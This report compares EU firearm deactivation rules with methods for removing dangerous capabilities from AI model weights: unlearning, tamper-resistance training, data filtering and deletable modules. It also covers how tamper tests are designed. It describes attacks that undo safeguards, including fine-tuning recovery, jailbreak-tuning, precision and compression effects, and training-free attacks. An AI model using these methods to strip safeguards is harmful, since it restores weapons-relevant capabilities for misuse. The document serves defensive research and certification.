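The Commission had until 14 September 2018 to write the technical specifications, and adopted them four months late as Implementing Directive 2019/69. National authorities check models against the specifications, and each country should name a focal point to share the results with the others. Otherwise, an importer could try to sell a model in one country after another had rejected it.

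The network of focal points is incomplete. The Commission's list has blank entries for Cyprus, Greece, Luxembourg, Malta and Poland. The Netherlands has not appointed a focal point because it bans alarm guns completely. Germany's focal point is its national measurement institute, while in several other countries it is a police department.

The testing rules also had to cover guns made outside the EU. In October 2022 the Commission described convertible alarm guns as "flooding the EU market". It proposed that importers either show that a model met the 2019 specifications or import it as a firearm, and it planned to publish a list of non-convertible models. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted new import and export rules in December 2024.

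### Late and uneven adoption

Member states had to put most of the 2017 directive into national law by 14 September 2018. In July 2019 the Commission sent reasoned opinions, the last formal warning before it can take a country to court, to 20 states that had not reported doing so. By April 2020, 17 states had reported full adoption.

In Case C-482/17, the Czech Republic, supported by Hungary and Poland, asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the directive. It argued that the EU had used its internal market powers to make crime policy, and that the new restrictions were disproportionate. It also objected to an exemption that in practice benefited Switzerland, where soldiers may keep their service rifles after leaving the army. The court rejected the challenge in December 2019.

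The Commission's 2021 report gives the fullest account of adoption. In August 2021, 80 cases were open against member states for failing to report national measures on the directive and related laws. Only ten countries had adopted all the main changes, including the technical rules of 2019. The count of ten is lower than the April 2020 count because it covers more laws and because the Commission examined the measures itself instead of relying on governments' reports. The Commission also found that some countries had adopted rules incorrectly, but the delays prevented a full check.

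More countries had adopted the rules on deactivated guns than those on blank-firing guns. All but three had adopted the rules on declaring, verifying and marking deactivated guns. Five had not fully adopted the rules on blank-firing guns, and only 13 had fully adopted the 2019 specifications for alarm guns. One of the five was Slovakia, which had supplied the Paris weapons, but it had already tightened its own law in 2015, so its incomplete adoption may have mattered less than it appears.

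Countries also interpreted the rules differently. The directive sets only minimum rules, so countries are entitled to adopt stricter ones, and a gun can then have a different legal status on each side of a border. At a meeting the European Commission held in June 2026, representatives of manufacturers, dealers, hunters, sport shooters and collectors complained that some countries had stricter rules. They saw these differences as obstacles to trade and lawful use, according to the Commission's *Reality Check for the Evaluation of the Firearms Directive* (2026).

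### Where the illegal supply moved

The Commission's 2021 report concludes that "all stakeholders" considered the directive instrumental in dealing with reactivated and converted guns. This is weak evidence of success, because the report does not compare the number of reactivated guns before and after the reforms, and most of its figures are about other kinds of gun.

Between 2016 and 2020, European police seized 15,949 alarm guns of just three brands. Most of the seizures came from coordinated police operations, so the number partly reflects police effort. Still, the seizures show that convertible alarm guns were easy to obtain after the common deactivation standard came in.

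Guns altered to Flobert calibres were another replacement. The Commission distinguishes traditional designs, which are too weak to fire more lethal ammunition, from modern ones based on full-power guns, whose mechanisms can still handle it. Illegal conversion of the modern kind led to thousands of seizures. The Commission says some people exploited late or incorrect adoption of the directive by altering guns in countries where the Flobert version needed only a declaration, or not even that.

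The Commission did not think this required a new law. Flobert ammunition uses a combustible propellant, and the directive's definition of a firearm does not mention calibre or power, so these guns already counted as firearms. The Commission asked member states to classify them correctly. Authorities had so far found manufacturers of these guns only in Slovakia and Czechia.

Police were also seizing more airsoft guns that criminals had converted to fire live ammunition. Airsoft guns shoot plastic pellets with compressed gas, so the directive doesn't cover them, although some countries regulate them as firearms. Antique guns, which the directive leaves to national law, had been used in crimes, including a terrorist attack in Strasbourg in 2018. Other people had made guns instead of restoring deactivated ones, using a 3D printer or nearly finished parts imported by post.

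The Flobert cases are good evidence that traders look for the most lightly regulated product, as they did when Lithuania banned a single model of alarm pistol. But neither these cases nor those involving 3D-printed guns prove that the deactivation standard drove criminals to other sources. The move to Flobert guns followed Slovakia's own 2015 reform, and 3D-printed guns would probably have spread anyway as printers became cheaper.

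In response, the Commission said it would consider a broader rule requiring owners to declare any weapon that cannot fire but that someone with specialised tools and knowledge could convert. The rule would cover both deactivated guns and guns that had never been able to fire live ammunition, so there would be less to gain from moving between categories.

### Britain's separate path

Britain was still a member state when the regulation took effect, so the common specification applied there too. Guns outside its scope continued to follow the 2010 British specification, according to the government's guidance *Deactivated firearms*.

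The regulation contained no penalties. Lewis Nedas, a law firm whose firearms specialist was honorary solicitor to the dealers' trade association, asked how a court could punish someone who ignored it. Parliament responded by adding section 8A to the Firearms (Amendment) Act 1988, which created an offence covering defectively deactivated weapons.

Since December 2019, owners have also had to notify the Home Office when they acquire or transfer certain deactivated guns. Henry Krank's *The deactivated firearm UK Law as of 12 December 2019*, a gun dealer's summary, says the duty covers guns deactivated on or after 14 September 2018. People who keep a gun deactivated before April 2016 do not have to report it, but if they transfer it, they must have it deactivated again to the current standard and notify the Home Office.

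After leaving the EU, Britain kept the common specification but not the cross-border system around it. The amendments in *Part 15 Firearms* (2020) replaced references to member states with references to British authorities, and the rule on moving older guns between member states now covers moving them out of the United Kingdom. Britain also deleted the articles on additional national measures, transfers within the EU and notifying the Commission. EU countries no longer have to recognise a British certificate, and future European revisions will not apply automatically in Britain.

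### Reforms in progress

The Commission must report on the firearms directive every five years. Its first report after the 2017 changes was due in September 2020 and appeared 13 months late. Ecorys and its partners, including the Small Arms Survey, are now carrying out another evaluation, according to the consultancy's *Evaluation of the Firearms Directive*. The evaluation report is expected in late 2026, according to *New Developments in European Firearms Policy* (2026) by FACE, the European hunters' federation.

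In February 2026 the Commission also proposed a directive on firearms crime, with common definitions of offences and minimum rules on penalties. The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 4 December 2026 and will next negotiate with the European Parliament. A recital in the text they approved, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), treats unauthorised reactivation as illicit manufacturing, on the grounds that a person who restores a gun is in effect making one. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tougher fight against firearms trafficking, targeting 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports that the proposal would not change the existing rules on lawful possession and manufacture.

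## Can a dangerous capability be removed from a model's weights?

The European deactivation standard could list operations on metal parts because gunsmiths already knew how to disable a gun. Nobody has an equivalent list for AI models. Researchers have tried editing the finished model, training it to withstand later fine-tuning, filtering its training data, and confining dangerous knowledge to modules that the developer can delete. Filtering and deletable modules have held up best so far, but mostly for factual knowledge in small models, and enough fine-tuning would probably undo either.

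### Editing a finished model

Unlearning suits a developer who discovers a dangerous skill late, after spending a great deal on training the model. It usually requires one set of text on the target subject and another on subjects the model should retain. A common technique, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), changes the model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Training pushes these numbers in a random direction when the model processes text on the target subject, so the later layers receive noise. It keeps the numbers as they were for the other text. Other techniques change the model's output by making the correct next word less likely whenever the target subject comes up.

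*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to distrust a model's output as evidence of forgetting. The last step in a language model turns internal activity into word probabilities, and some changes in that activity barely affect the probabilities. Information stored in those changes is almost invisible in the output but fully present one step earlier. The paper proves a minimum for the information inside the model and a maximum for the information in its output. These limits depend on different parts of the model, so the maximum for the output can be close to zero while the minimum for the inside stays high.

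Proud and Fram, of the AI company Reflection, wanted an edit that a developer could apply after training, that would survive attack, and that would spare neighbouring skills. They tested public models with 67 million to 8 billion parameters (roughly, weights), mostly Qwen3-8B. Besides Perl, their harmless stand-ins included geography facts and invented facts about film directors. No method they tried met all three requirements.

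In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse certain geography questions, and to name a plausible wrong place if someone stripped out the refusals. Both copies refused all 159 test questions. The researchers then had a much weaker model propose answers and asked the defended models whether each one was correct. When the true answer was among the options, the defended models picked it about 91 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the original model. The knowledge had clearly survived, but it would have been of little use to an attacker here, because over all 159 facts the defended models' choices were right 83.7 percent of the time, while the weak model's own majority answer was right 85.2 percent of the time.

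Proud and Fram ran the model's Perl programs and counted how many passed a set of tests. In the run they measured most closely, which edited all 36 layers, the pass rate started at 94 percent, fell slowly for more than 360 training steps, and then dropped from 45.5 to 11.4 percent within six steps. A developer who wants to stop after Perl is gone but before anything else breaks therefore has very few steps in which to do it. When Proud and Fram tried to stop five such runs automatically, three exceeded the limit on damage to Bash before Perl had fallen far enough. They then added Bash to the material that training was meant to protect, but all five new runs still damaged Bash first.

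Editing a single layer was easier to control than making broader edits, which were hard to stop in time. Perl ability declined gradually, and all five runs reached the target without exceeding the limits on collateral damage. But training on eight examples undid at least half of the removal in every run. The number of layers may not fully explain the difference, because the experiments also varied which layers the researchers edited and how strongly.

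Rounding can also undo an edit. Developers usually train a model with 32-bit numbers and publish it with 16-bit numbers, which take half the space. The conversion erases any change smaller than about 0.2 to 0.4 percent of a weight's value. In two early Perl removals, the drop in the model's probability of writing correct Perl was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved file than in the training copy. Rounding may not explain the whole difference, because the arithmetic used to run the model also changed and a follow-up test on removal was inconclusive. Still, a developer could measure a successful removal and then publish a model that has regained much of the capability.

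Rounding affected attacks in the same way. The gentlest attack lost about 82 percent of its gains, but stronger ones kept almost all of theirs, so rounding is no defence. A certifier would have to test the exact file the public will download, in the way people will run it.

Proud and Fram tried four ways of finding where a model stores a piece of knowledge and editing only that part, and none clearly beat edits made without such a search. One lowered accuracy on film facts from 0.90 to about 0.68 before it began to damage neighbouring facts.

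The paper acknowledges that its experiments used harmless stand-ins and small models, that several results came from exploratory runs, and that a failed attack proves only that that particular attack failed. Perl may also be harder to remove than some dangerous skills, because it shares so much with other programming languages. An obscure laboratory technique might be easier to remove cleanly. The paper concludes that unlearning "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today", where a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release.

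### Training against simulated attacks

Instead of hoping that an edit will survive fine-tuning, a developer can rehearse the attack during training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method of this kind called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. It starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. A simulated attacker then fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, and the training program measures how well the attack worked and adjusts the original weights to make it work less well. The program repeats this 750 times. In slightly simplified form, it minimises

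$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here *a*(θ) is the model after attack *a*. The first loss is low when the attacked model still does badly on the target subject, and the second is low when the model keeps its other abilities. The two λ values set the balance between these aims. The first term is an average over attacks the developer has thought of, whereas the kind of certificate described earlier has to limit what the worst attack within the budget can achieve, which is much harder.

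The choice of the first loss mattered a good deal. When the researchers tried to maximize the attacker's error, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. Training the model to stay as uncertain as possible about the target subject worked better.

"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested TAR, a method for making unlearning resist fine-tuning, on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The test used multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology, where guessing scores 25 percent. The original model scored 70.5 percent. After 28 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 1,000 steps long but some 5,000, the TAR model averaged 31.3 percent, while models with other unlearning methods averaged 57 to 60 percent. But TAR also cut the score for general knowledge from 67.3 to 54.9 percent, and it did not withstand the two attacks that used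 parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a popular form that needs less compute because it trains only a small number of weights.

Later work was less encouraging. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left TAR out of its comparison because the method was delicate and needed a lot of compute, and because two other groups had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) showed that attackers may not need to fine-tune. On models with defences against fine-tuning, two attacks that need little compute and no training raised the success rate of harmful requests from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent.

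### Leaving the knowledge out

A model trained on filtered data is more like an alarm pistol than a deactivated gun because it never had the dangerous capability. The main concern is how hard that capability would be to add.

O'Brien and colleagues, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using the same design but different training data. They wanted to keep out the knowledge measured by a public test of weapons-related biology. The test's questions are harmless in themselves.

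The filter had two stages. First, a language model drew up a blocklist of key terms from 24,453 documents on the target topics. Training documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90 percent of the total, passed without further checks. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then examined the rest and rejected those it classified as likely to contain the target knowledge. The whole process used less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model.

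The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the blocklist caught, about 8.4 percent of those in the main training phase. This must have removed a lot of ordinary biology, since "pathogen" was one of the blocked terms, but the researchers chose to err on the side of removing too much.

The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the test in which they judged each answer separately. Their general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not measurably decline. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biology text related to the target topics. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with defences added after training. Rosati and colleagues dispute that filtering explains this result, because they could largely erase the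 difference by rescaling the weights without changing the model's outputs.

Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles the internal activity set off by harmful text. This gives filtering an advantage, since most people who fine-tune a downloaded model have innocent reasons.

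A model without hazardous knowledge can still use hazardous text that someone supplies at run time. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that an AI model wrote from the summaries of biology papers. Adding circuit breaking largely stopped filtered models from using the summaries, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find such a text could read it without the model. This is enough for looking up a fact, but a novice may still want help to understand the text or combine it with others.

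The same group also tried teaching models false biology and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a few documents but not for general tendencies, such as toxic language or willingness to help with a harmful request. Casper and colleagues report mixed results elsewhere, including one filter that was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. These results are hard to explain because developers rarely publish how much data they removed.

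Unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents, so filtering out whole documents is wasteful. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead, so the model can still learn from the rest of the document.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to about a billion parameters on filtered text, with medicine as the harmless stand-in. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the discarded medical text, which made the model worse at predicting it. Their largest model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model. A model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million, and one that had also undergone RMU needed 0.15 million. The advantage over filtering alone grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold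 in the largest.

Adding this resistance raised the largest model's error in biology, the subject closest to medicine, somewhat more than filtering alone did. 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model.

Filtering alone failed after 0.10 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's study, while O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood up to 305 million. These results are not directly comparable, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical text, which probably depends partly on style and vocabulary, while O'Brien and colleagues asked questions that required specific facts. A certificate of resistance to a certain number of tokens would mean little without a description of how the certifier measured recovery.

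### Biological models trained without viruses

Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text, and developers usually release them with open weights. Several developers have left viral data out of training as a precaution. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested this safeguard by fine-tuning Evo 2 on some of these viruses and checking whether the ability spread to others. Without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, it is hard to know how much of the ability the filter had removed.

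In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained matched models with and without viral proteins in their training data, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. One test compared the models' predictions of how mutations affect proteins with laboratory measurements. In the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation between the two by 0.124 for viral proteins and left it almost unchanged for others. The effect tended to grow with model size.

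However, the loss varied widely between virus families. One family accounted for most of it, and was the only one for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had reduced the largest model's ability to predict mutations. A certificate stating that this model had lost its skill with viral proteins would have been right on average but misleading for some families.

Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. Most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary.

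### Modules that a developer can delete

A developer who filters virology out of the training data gets a model that nobody can use for virology, including vaccine researchers. Serving those researchers would require training a second model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method intended to produce both versions in a single training run, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). Most of the team came from the company AE Studio and worked with researchers at Anthropic.

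GRAM adds several small modules to each layer of the network, one for each sensitive subject, and needs training texts to be labeled by subject. When the model trains on general text, the main part of the network learns from it. When it trains on a virology text, the main part and the virology module are both used to predict the next word, but training mainly updates the module. Virology knowledge therefore collects in the module, which the developer can delete before publishing the weights. The developer can keep the complete model on its own servers for approved users.

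Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the main part of the model as frozen during training on sensitive text. In the paper's main experiment, however, the main part also learned from about half of the batches of sensitive text. Training it this way makes the full model better at the subject but leaves more of the knowledge behind after deletion.

That experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and Lisp, a less common programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each module can be on or off, so one training run gives sixteen configurations. Roland and colleagues compared five of these with models trained separately on filtered data, which took five times as much computing in total. The two methods were about equally good at removing subjects and preserving the rest.

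One measure of removal is how much ordinary training a standard model would need to match the tested model's error on the removed subject, as a share of the standard model's full training run. A score of 1 means the ability is intact. Removed subjects usually scored well above zero. In a small trial with children's stories, a topic the model was supposed to have forgotten scored 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering. Much of that score probably reflects general language ability, which helps with any text, so it is difficult to say what score should count as removal.

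The researchers also tried to restore the removed subjects by fine-tuning on about half a million tokens. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering did, while a model that had undergone unlearning regained most of what it had lost. This is good evidence that GRAM is comparable to filtering, but weak evidence that it would stop a serious attacker. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much text, and Roland and colleagues themselves expect a larger attack to partly restore the missing knowledge even in filtered models.

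GRAM had a clear advantage when labels were missing. When only half of the training text was labelled, filtering let much of the sensitive material through, and removed subjects scored 0.85, compared with 0.60 under GRAM. The paper suggests that once a module has begun to specialise, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text. This would be useful because no developer can label trillions of words without mistakes.

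Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and removal became more effective as models grew, though they ran the two largest sizes only once each. Nobody has tested GRAM at the scale of leading models. Anthropic has not used it in any Claude model and is unsure whether it ever will. It is unclear whether the separation would last through the further training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot.

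### Could a model work out what it never read?

Filtering and GRAM both depend on someone being able to identify the texts that a dangerous ability comes from. If a model can infer the missing knowledge from permitted material, neither method will remove the ability completely.

Some of the evidence on this is reassuring. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size in experiments by Roland and colleagues and by Maiwald and colleagues. If larger models were reconstructing the missing subject from general knowledge, we would expect the gap to shrink.

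But Maiwald and colleagues also found that permitted data could rebuild some of the skill. They fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed. Its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 percent of the gap to the unfiltered model before fine-tuning. On a second set of tests, the same fine-tuning closed 33 percent of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with this fine-tuning and remained ahead by 0.091, so having seen viruses still gave it an advantage. If a certificate set a fixed limit on skill, someone might push the model past it using data that nobody would think to restrict.

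Language models may be able to do more of this than protein models. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred general knowledge from scattered evidence in their training data. They consider it an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter. The filtering experiments described here cannot settle that question, because they did not use models trained to reason through long problems. O'Brien and colleagues did not even give their models the usual training to follow instructions.

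A model can presumably use reasoning to recover whatever follows from general principles, much as a good chemistry student can work out a reaction that the textbook omits. It is less likely to recover the result of a particular experiment or a practical detail that specialists learned by trial and error. Filtering should therefore stay effective for longer when a skill depends on such details. Repeating O'Brien and colleagues' experiment with a strong reasoning model would help test this, but it would require training one from scratch on filtered data, which is expensive.

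### Hacking and programming

Roland et al. and Anthropic both warn that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with harmless ones that no method can separate them. Cybersecurity is probably the clearest example. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which discusses how to give defenders an advantage in access to AI, pairs offensive skills with defensive ones: writing malware with building security tools, and scouting a target with gathering intelligence on threats. The work in each pair is much the same, so a model that can find a flaw for someone who wants to fix it can also find one for someone who wants to exploit it.

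The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Beam's developers tried to filter out offensive cyber knowledge. They excluded collections of exploits, malware source code and practical guidance on conducting attacks from the training data, and trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests. They then tested it on 50 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They judged its ability to carry out attacks on its own to be "competent but clearly bounded".

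Filtering may have made Beam weaker, but nobody can tell by how much without an unfiltered version to compare it with. The model remained competent without the most obviously offensive material. That competence presumably came from its knowledge of programming, networks and operating systems, which no developer would want to remove.

GRAM's cybersecurity results, which may look more promising, measure how well the model predicted academic papers on the subject. A model could do badly at this and still be able to read a program and notice a mistake in it. The Lisp result has a similar limitation, since knowing the syntax of one language is much narrower than understanding what a program does. Even separating two languages was difficult in Proud and Fram's experiments, where broad attempts to remove Perl from a finished model also damaged its ability with Bash.

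A serious cyberattack requires many steps. Proud and Fram suggest that future work try to disrupt the model's ability to connect them, which may be easier than removing each skill. They have not tested this yet, and it could harm legitimate work, because a long software project also requires a model to connect many steps.

These difficulties affect what a certifier could honestly claim. For a narrow area of biology, the developer could describe the material it left out, and the certifier could test for that knowledge. Even O'Brien and colleagues, though, relied on an existing test instead of deciding which knowledge was dangerous. For cyberattacks, there may be no separate body of knowledge to leave out. The certifier might then have to attest that the model's overall programming ability is below a certain level, and many developers would not want to publish a model that weak.

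## What would a tamper test have to include?

However a developer removes a capability, a certifier needs a rule for deciding whether the result passes. The pair of conditions that Proud and Fram wrote, one limiting collateral damage and the other limiting what the worst attack can recover, would work for any removal method. In full, the second condition also takes account of the numerical precision in which people run the model:

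$$U(\theta_0) - U(\theta) \le \epsilon$$

$$M_f\big(\text{cast}(a(\theta))\big) \le \tau \quad \text{for every attack } a \text{ in } \mathcal{A}(B) \text{ and every format } f \text{ in } \mathcal{F}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ₀, θ | The weights before and after the developer removes the capability |
| U, ε | A measure of the model's harmless abilities, and the largest loss allowed |
| B, 𝒜(B) | The attack budget, and all the attacks that fit within it |
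| a(θ) | The weights after one of those attacks |
| cast | Conversion to the precision in which people run the model, usually 16-bit numbers |
| f, ℱ | One question format, and all the formats in the test |
| M, τ | The model's score on the dangerous task, and the highest score that passes |

A model therefore fails if a single attack succeeds in a single format.

In the Perl experiments, ε included a limit on damage to ordinary text as well as to other programming languages. The model's prediction error could rise by no more than 0.05 nats, the usual unit for such errors. Proud and Fram accepted the removal once the model had lost a little over half of its original pass rate. That target is reasonable for research on a harmless stand-in but would be far too weak for a weapons skill. A certifier could instead set τ near the score of a model that never learned the subject. On questions with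 four options, that is about 25 percent, the result of guessing.

### Attacks, questions, files and repeats

A protocol can test only a sample of the attacks in 𝒜(B), so it should cover the main kinds. It should include several forms of fine-tuning, including training on harmless data. But Kuo and colleagues found that defences built to resist fine-tuning have failed against other kinds of tampering that require fewer resources. Casper and colleagues name several more kinds that researchers have not yet tried systematically on tamper-resistant models, including pruning, merging, compression, and distillation, in which a second model learns from the outputs of the first.

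Resistance to one kind of attack is weak evidence of resistance to another. Proud and Fram trained three models to keep refusing when an attacker tried to disable refusals without fine-tuning. Under that attack, these models refused 89 to almost 100 percent of requests, while models with ordinary refusal training refused none. But eight steps of fine-tuning were enough to remove the refusals from both groups.

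Testers also need to write their own questions. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught invented facts to small language models and then applied several unlearning methods. For comparison, they trained matching models that never saw the facts. Some of the unlearned models closely resembled the comparison models when the questions used the wording from training. With new wording, these unlearned models predicted the supposedly forgotten facts much better than the comparison models did, by 2.82 nats on average.

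For a practical skill, the tester should check whether the model's work succeeds. Measuring how much probability the model gives to a correct answer takes less work but can mislead. Proud and Fram compared two unlearning methods after each had lowered that probability by the same amount. One method had removed 76 to 93 percent of the models' ability to write working Perl, and the other only 8 to 15 percent.

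The test has to start from the exact files the developer will publish, but an attacker can keep the altered weights at a higher precision. A careful tester would therefore score the attacked model at both precisions and count the worse result. The test should also include the common compressed versions, because many people run models in heavily compressed form, and Proud and Fram cite earlier work in which compression to 4-bit numbers restored unlearned information.

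Finally, results vary between runs. Yang and Yeung retrained their comparison models, changing only the randomness in training. In a typical model family, about one fact in ten shifted by more than 0.93 nats, and in the least stable family, about one in ten shifted by more than 2.92. A tester who runs an attack once may get an unusually weak result by chance. An attacker can run it many times and keep the best result, so the certificate should depend on the most successful run, not the average.

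### Can the testers break anything?

A failed attack may mean that the model is robust or that the testers are not very good at attacking. A positive control, in which the testers run the same attacks on a model with a weak defence, helps to separate these explanations. If they can't undo the weak defence, their failure against the new model is not evidence that it is robust.

Proud and Fram applied this rule to their own work. They had partly removed some facts about films with a new method and wanted to know whether the facts would come back. They first attacked a model edited with RMU, a method that fine-tuning can usually undo, and recovered less than half of what the model had lost, so they did not try the attack on the new method. The EU's 2017 trial of its revised deactivation rules apparently had no such control. An equivalent for guns would be to also give the testers some poorly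 deactivated weapons, to check that they could restore one.

A tamper test should also be checked on a model that ought to pass. Yang and Yeung first tried fixed limits, of the kind a regulator might choose, on 45 combinations of model and random seed. The comparison model, which had never seen the facts, met all the limits in only one case. The limits were at fault, since even the model with nothing removed failed the limit on retained knowledge in 41 cases. A certifier using them would have rejected almost every developer, however good the removal. A better-designed check accepted the comparison model in 44 cases and rejected the model with nothing removed in all 45.

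A test can also be too small to fail anyone. Yang and Yeung's check ranks a model's errors on *m* removed facts against its errors on *n* facts it never saw. If the model has kept the removed facts, its errors on them should be lower. Chance alone could produce the most extreme ranking with a probability of one in $\binom{m+n}{m}$, the number of ways to choose *m* items from *m* + *n*. When the tester checks *K* models and accepts a false-alarm rate of α, the check can reject a model only if

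$$\binom{m+n}{m} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha}$$

With four facts of each kind, the left side is 70. The right side was as high as 400, for 20 models and a rate of 5 percent, so the check could not reject any of the 820 unlearned models, however much they remembered. Using 16 unseen facts instead of four took almost no extra work. It raised the left side to 4,845, and the check rejected 498 of the same models.

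Another control is to teach the model something new and harmless. A model that can't learn anything will resist every attempt to restore a capability, but it will also be useless to people who want to adapt it. Proud and Fram taught invented facts to models edited with one of their methods. The edited models learned five of eight, and the original learned six. This rules out a complete loss of the ability to learn, though eight facts are too few to detect a smaller loss.

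Even with good controls, a pass is much weaker evidence than a failure, because it covers only the attacks the testers tried. Yang and Yeung describe a model that passes their check as "not demonstrably retaining" the facts. Of the 322 models that passed, only 28 percent closely matched a model that had never learned those facts.

Tests that rely only on questions are also easy to fool. In 12 of the 45 cases, a model with all its knowledge intact passed every question-based check because the researchers had suppressed the right answers. They point out that such a model would relearn the facts at once, which is a good reason for a tamper test to include attacks on the model as well as questions.

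A tamper test should return "uncertified", rather than a pass or fail, if the positive control fails or the test has too few questions. It should do the same when a model can infer the removed facts from material it was allowed to keep, because even a model trained without those facts would then appear to have been trained on them.

### TamperBench

The broadest attempt at such a test is the public toolkit in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, February 2026). *TamperBench* ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had a published defence. Six attacks used malicious fine-tuning, two used fine-tuning on harmless data, and one altered the model's internal activity while it ran.

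Whether fine-tuning works can depend on small choices, such as how much to change the model at each training step. The researchers therefore used a search program to try 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of a model and an attack. An automated grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. The researchers kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. Testing one model this way takes 360 attack runs, which is manageable for a small model but would be expensive for a leading one.

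The limit on lost ability matters because an attack can make a model comply with harmful requests but leave it too impaired to be useful. Without the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, down from 59 percent. Proud and Fram's condition has no such limit for the attacked model, and it doesn't need one if the test measures real skill, because a model that can do the dangerous task is dangerous even if it has lost other abilities.

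Every model scored above 0.74 under its most effective attack. For 14 of the 21 models, that attack was some form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with manipulative prompts. Jailbreak-tuning averaged 0.84, but ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82, so the ranking of attacks matters less than the fact that several kinds worked. In a smaller trial, the same attack brought Llama-3-70B to 0.93 and its 8-billion-parameter counterpart to 0.83.

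The ranking of defences is less settled. The February abstract of *TamperBench* (2026) named Triplet as a leading defence. The version for an August conference dropped that statement and concluded that current defences largely fail. Triplet is probably the method that the August version calls CRL. The CRL model scored 0.85 on average under malicious attacks, the same as the undefended model. TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, lowered the worst score by 0.12. But the TAR model scored only about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model.

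TamperBench would need changes before a certifier could use it to test capability removal. Its experiments measured whether models kept refusing harmful requests, not whether they had lost the ability to fulfil them, although Hossain and colleagues say the toolkit can test that too. The choice of grader also affects the result. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 under malicious attacks with one automated grader and 0.76 with another. A standard with a pass mark of 0.8 would have to name the grader, because the same model could pass with one and fail with the other.

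### Scoring the whole attack

TamperBench scores a model after an attack has finished. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, instead measure it throughout, because a model that holds out for 400 training steps is more resistant than one that gives way at step 50, even if both end up the same. Their measure is the area under safety multiplied by capability:

$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

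TRI stands for tamper resistance integral, *t* is the number of fine-tuning steps so far, and *T* is the total. Safety is the share of questions the model gets wrong on WMDP-Bio, a public test of weapons-related biology. Capability is its average score on three general tests. Multiplying the two prevents a model from earning a high score by becoming useless. Dahlgren and Muhamed tested each model every 100 steps, up to 500, and estimated the integral from those points. Their published scores lie between 0 and 1, so they evidently divided the integral by the number of steps.

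The following example uses invented numbers for three models and an attack of 400 steps.

| Step | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
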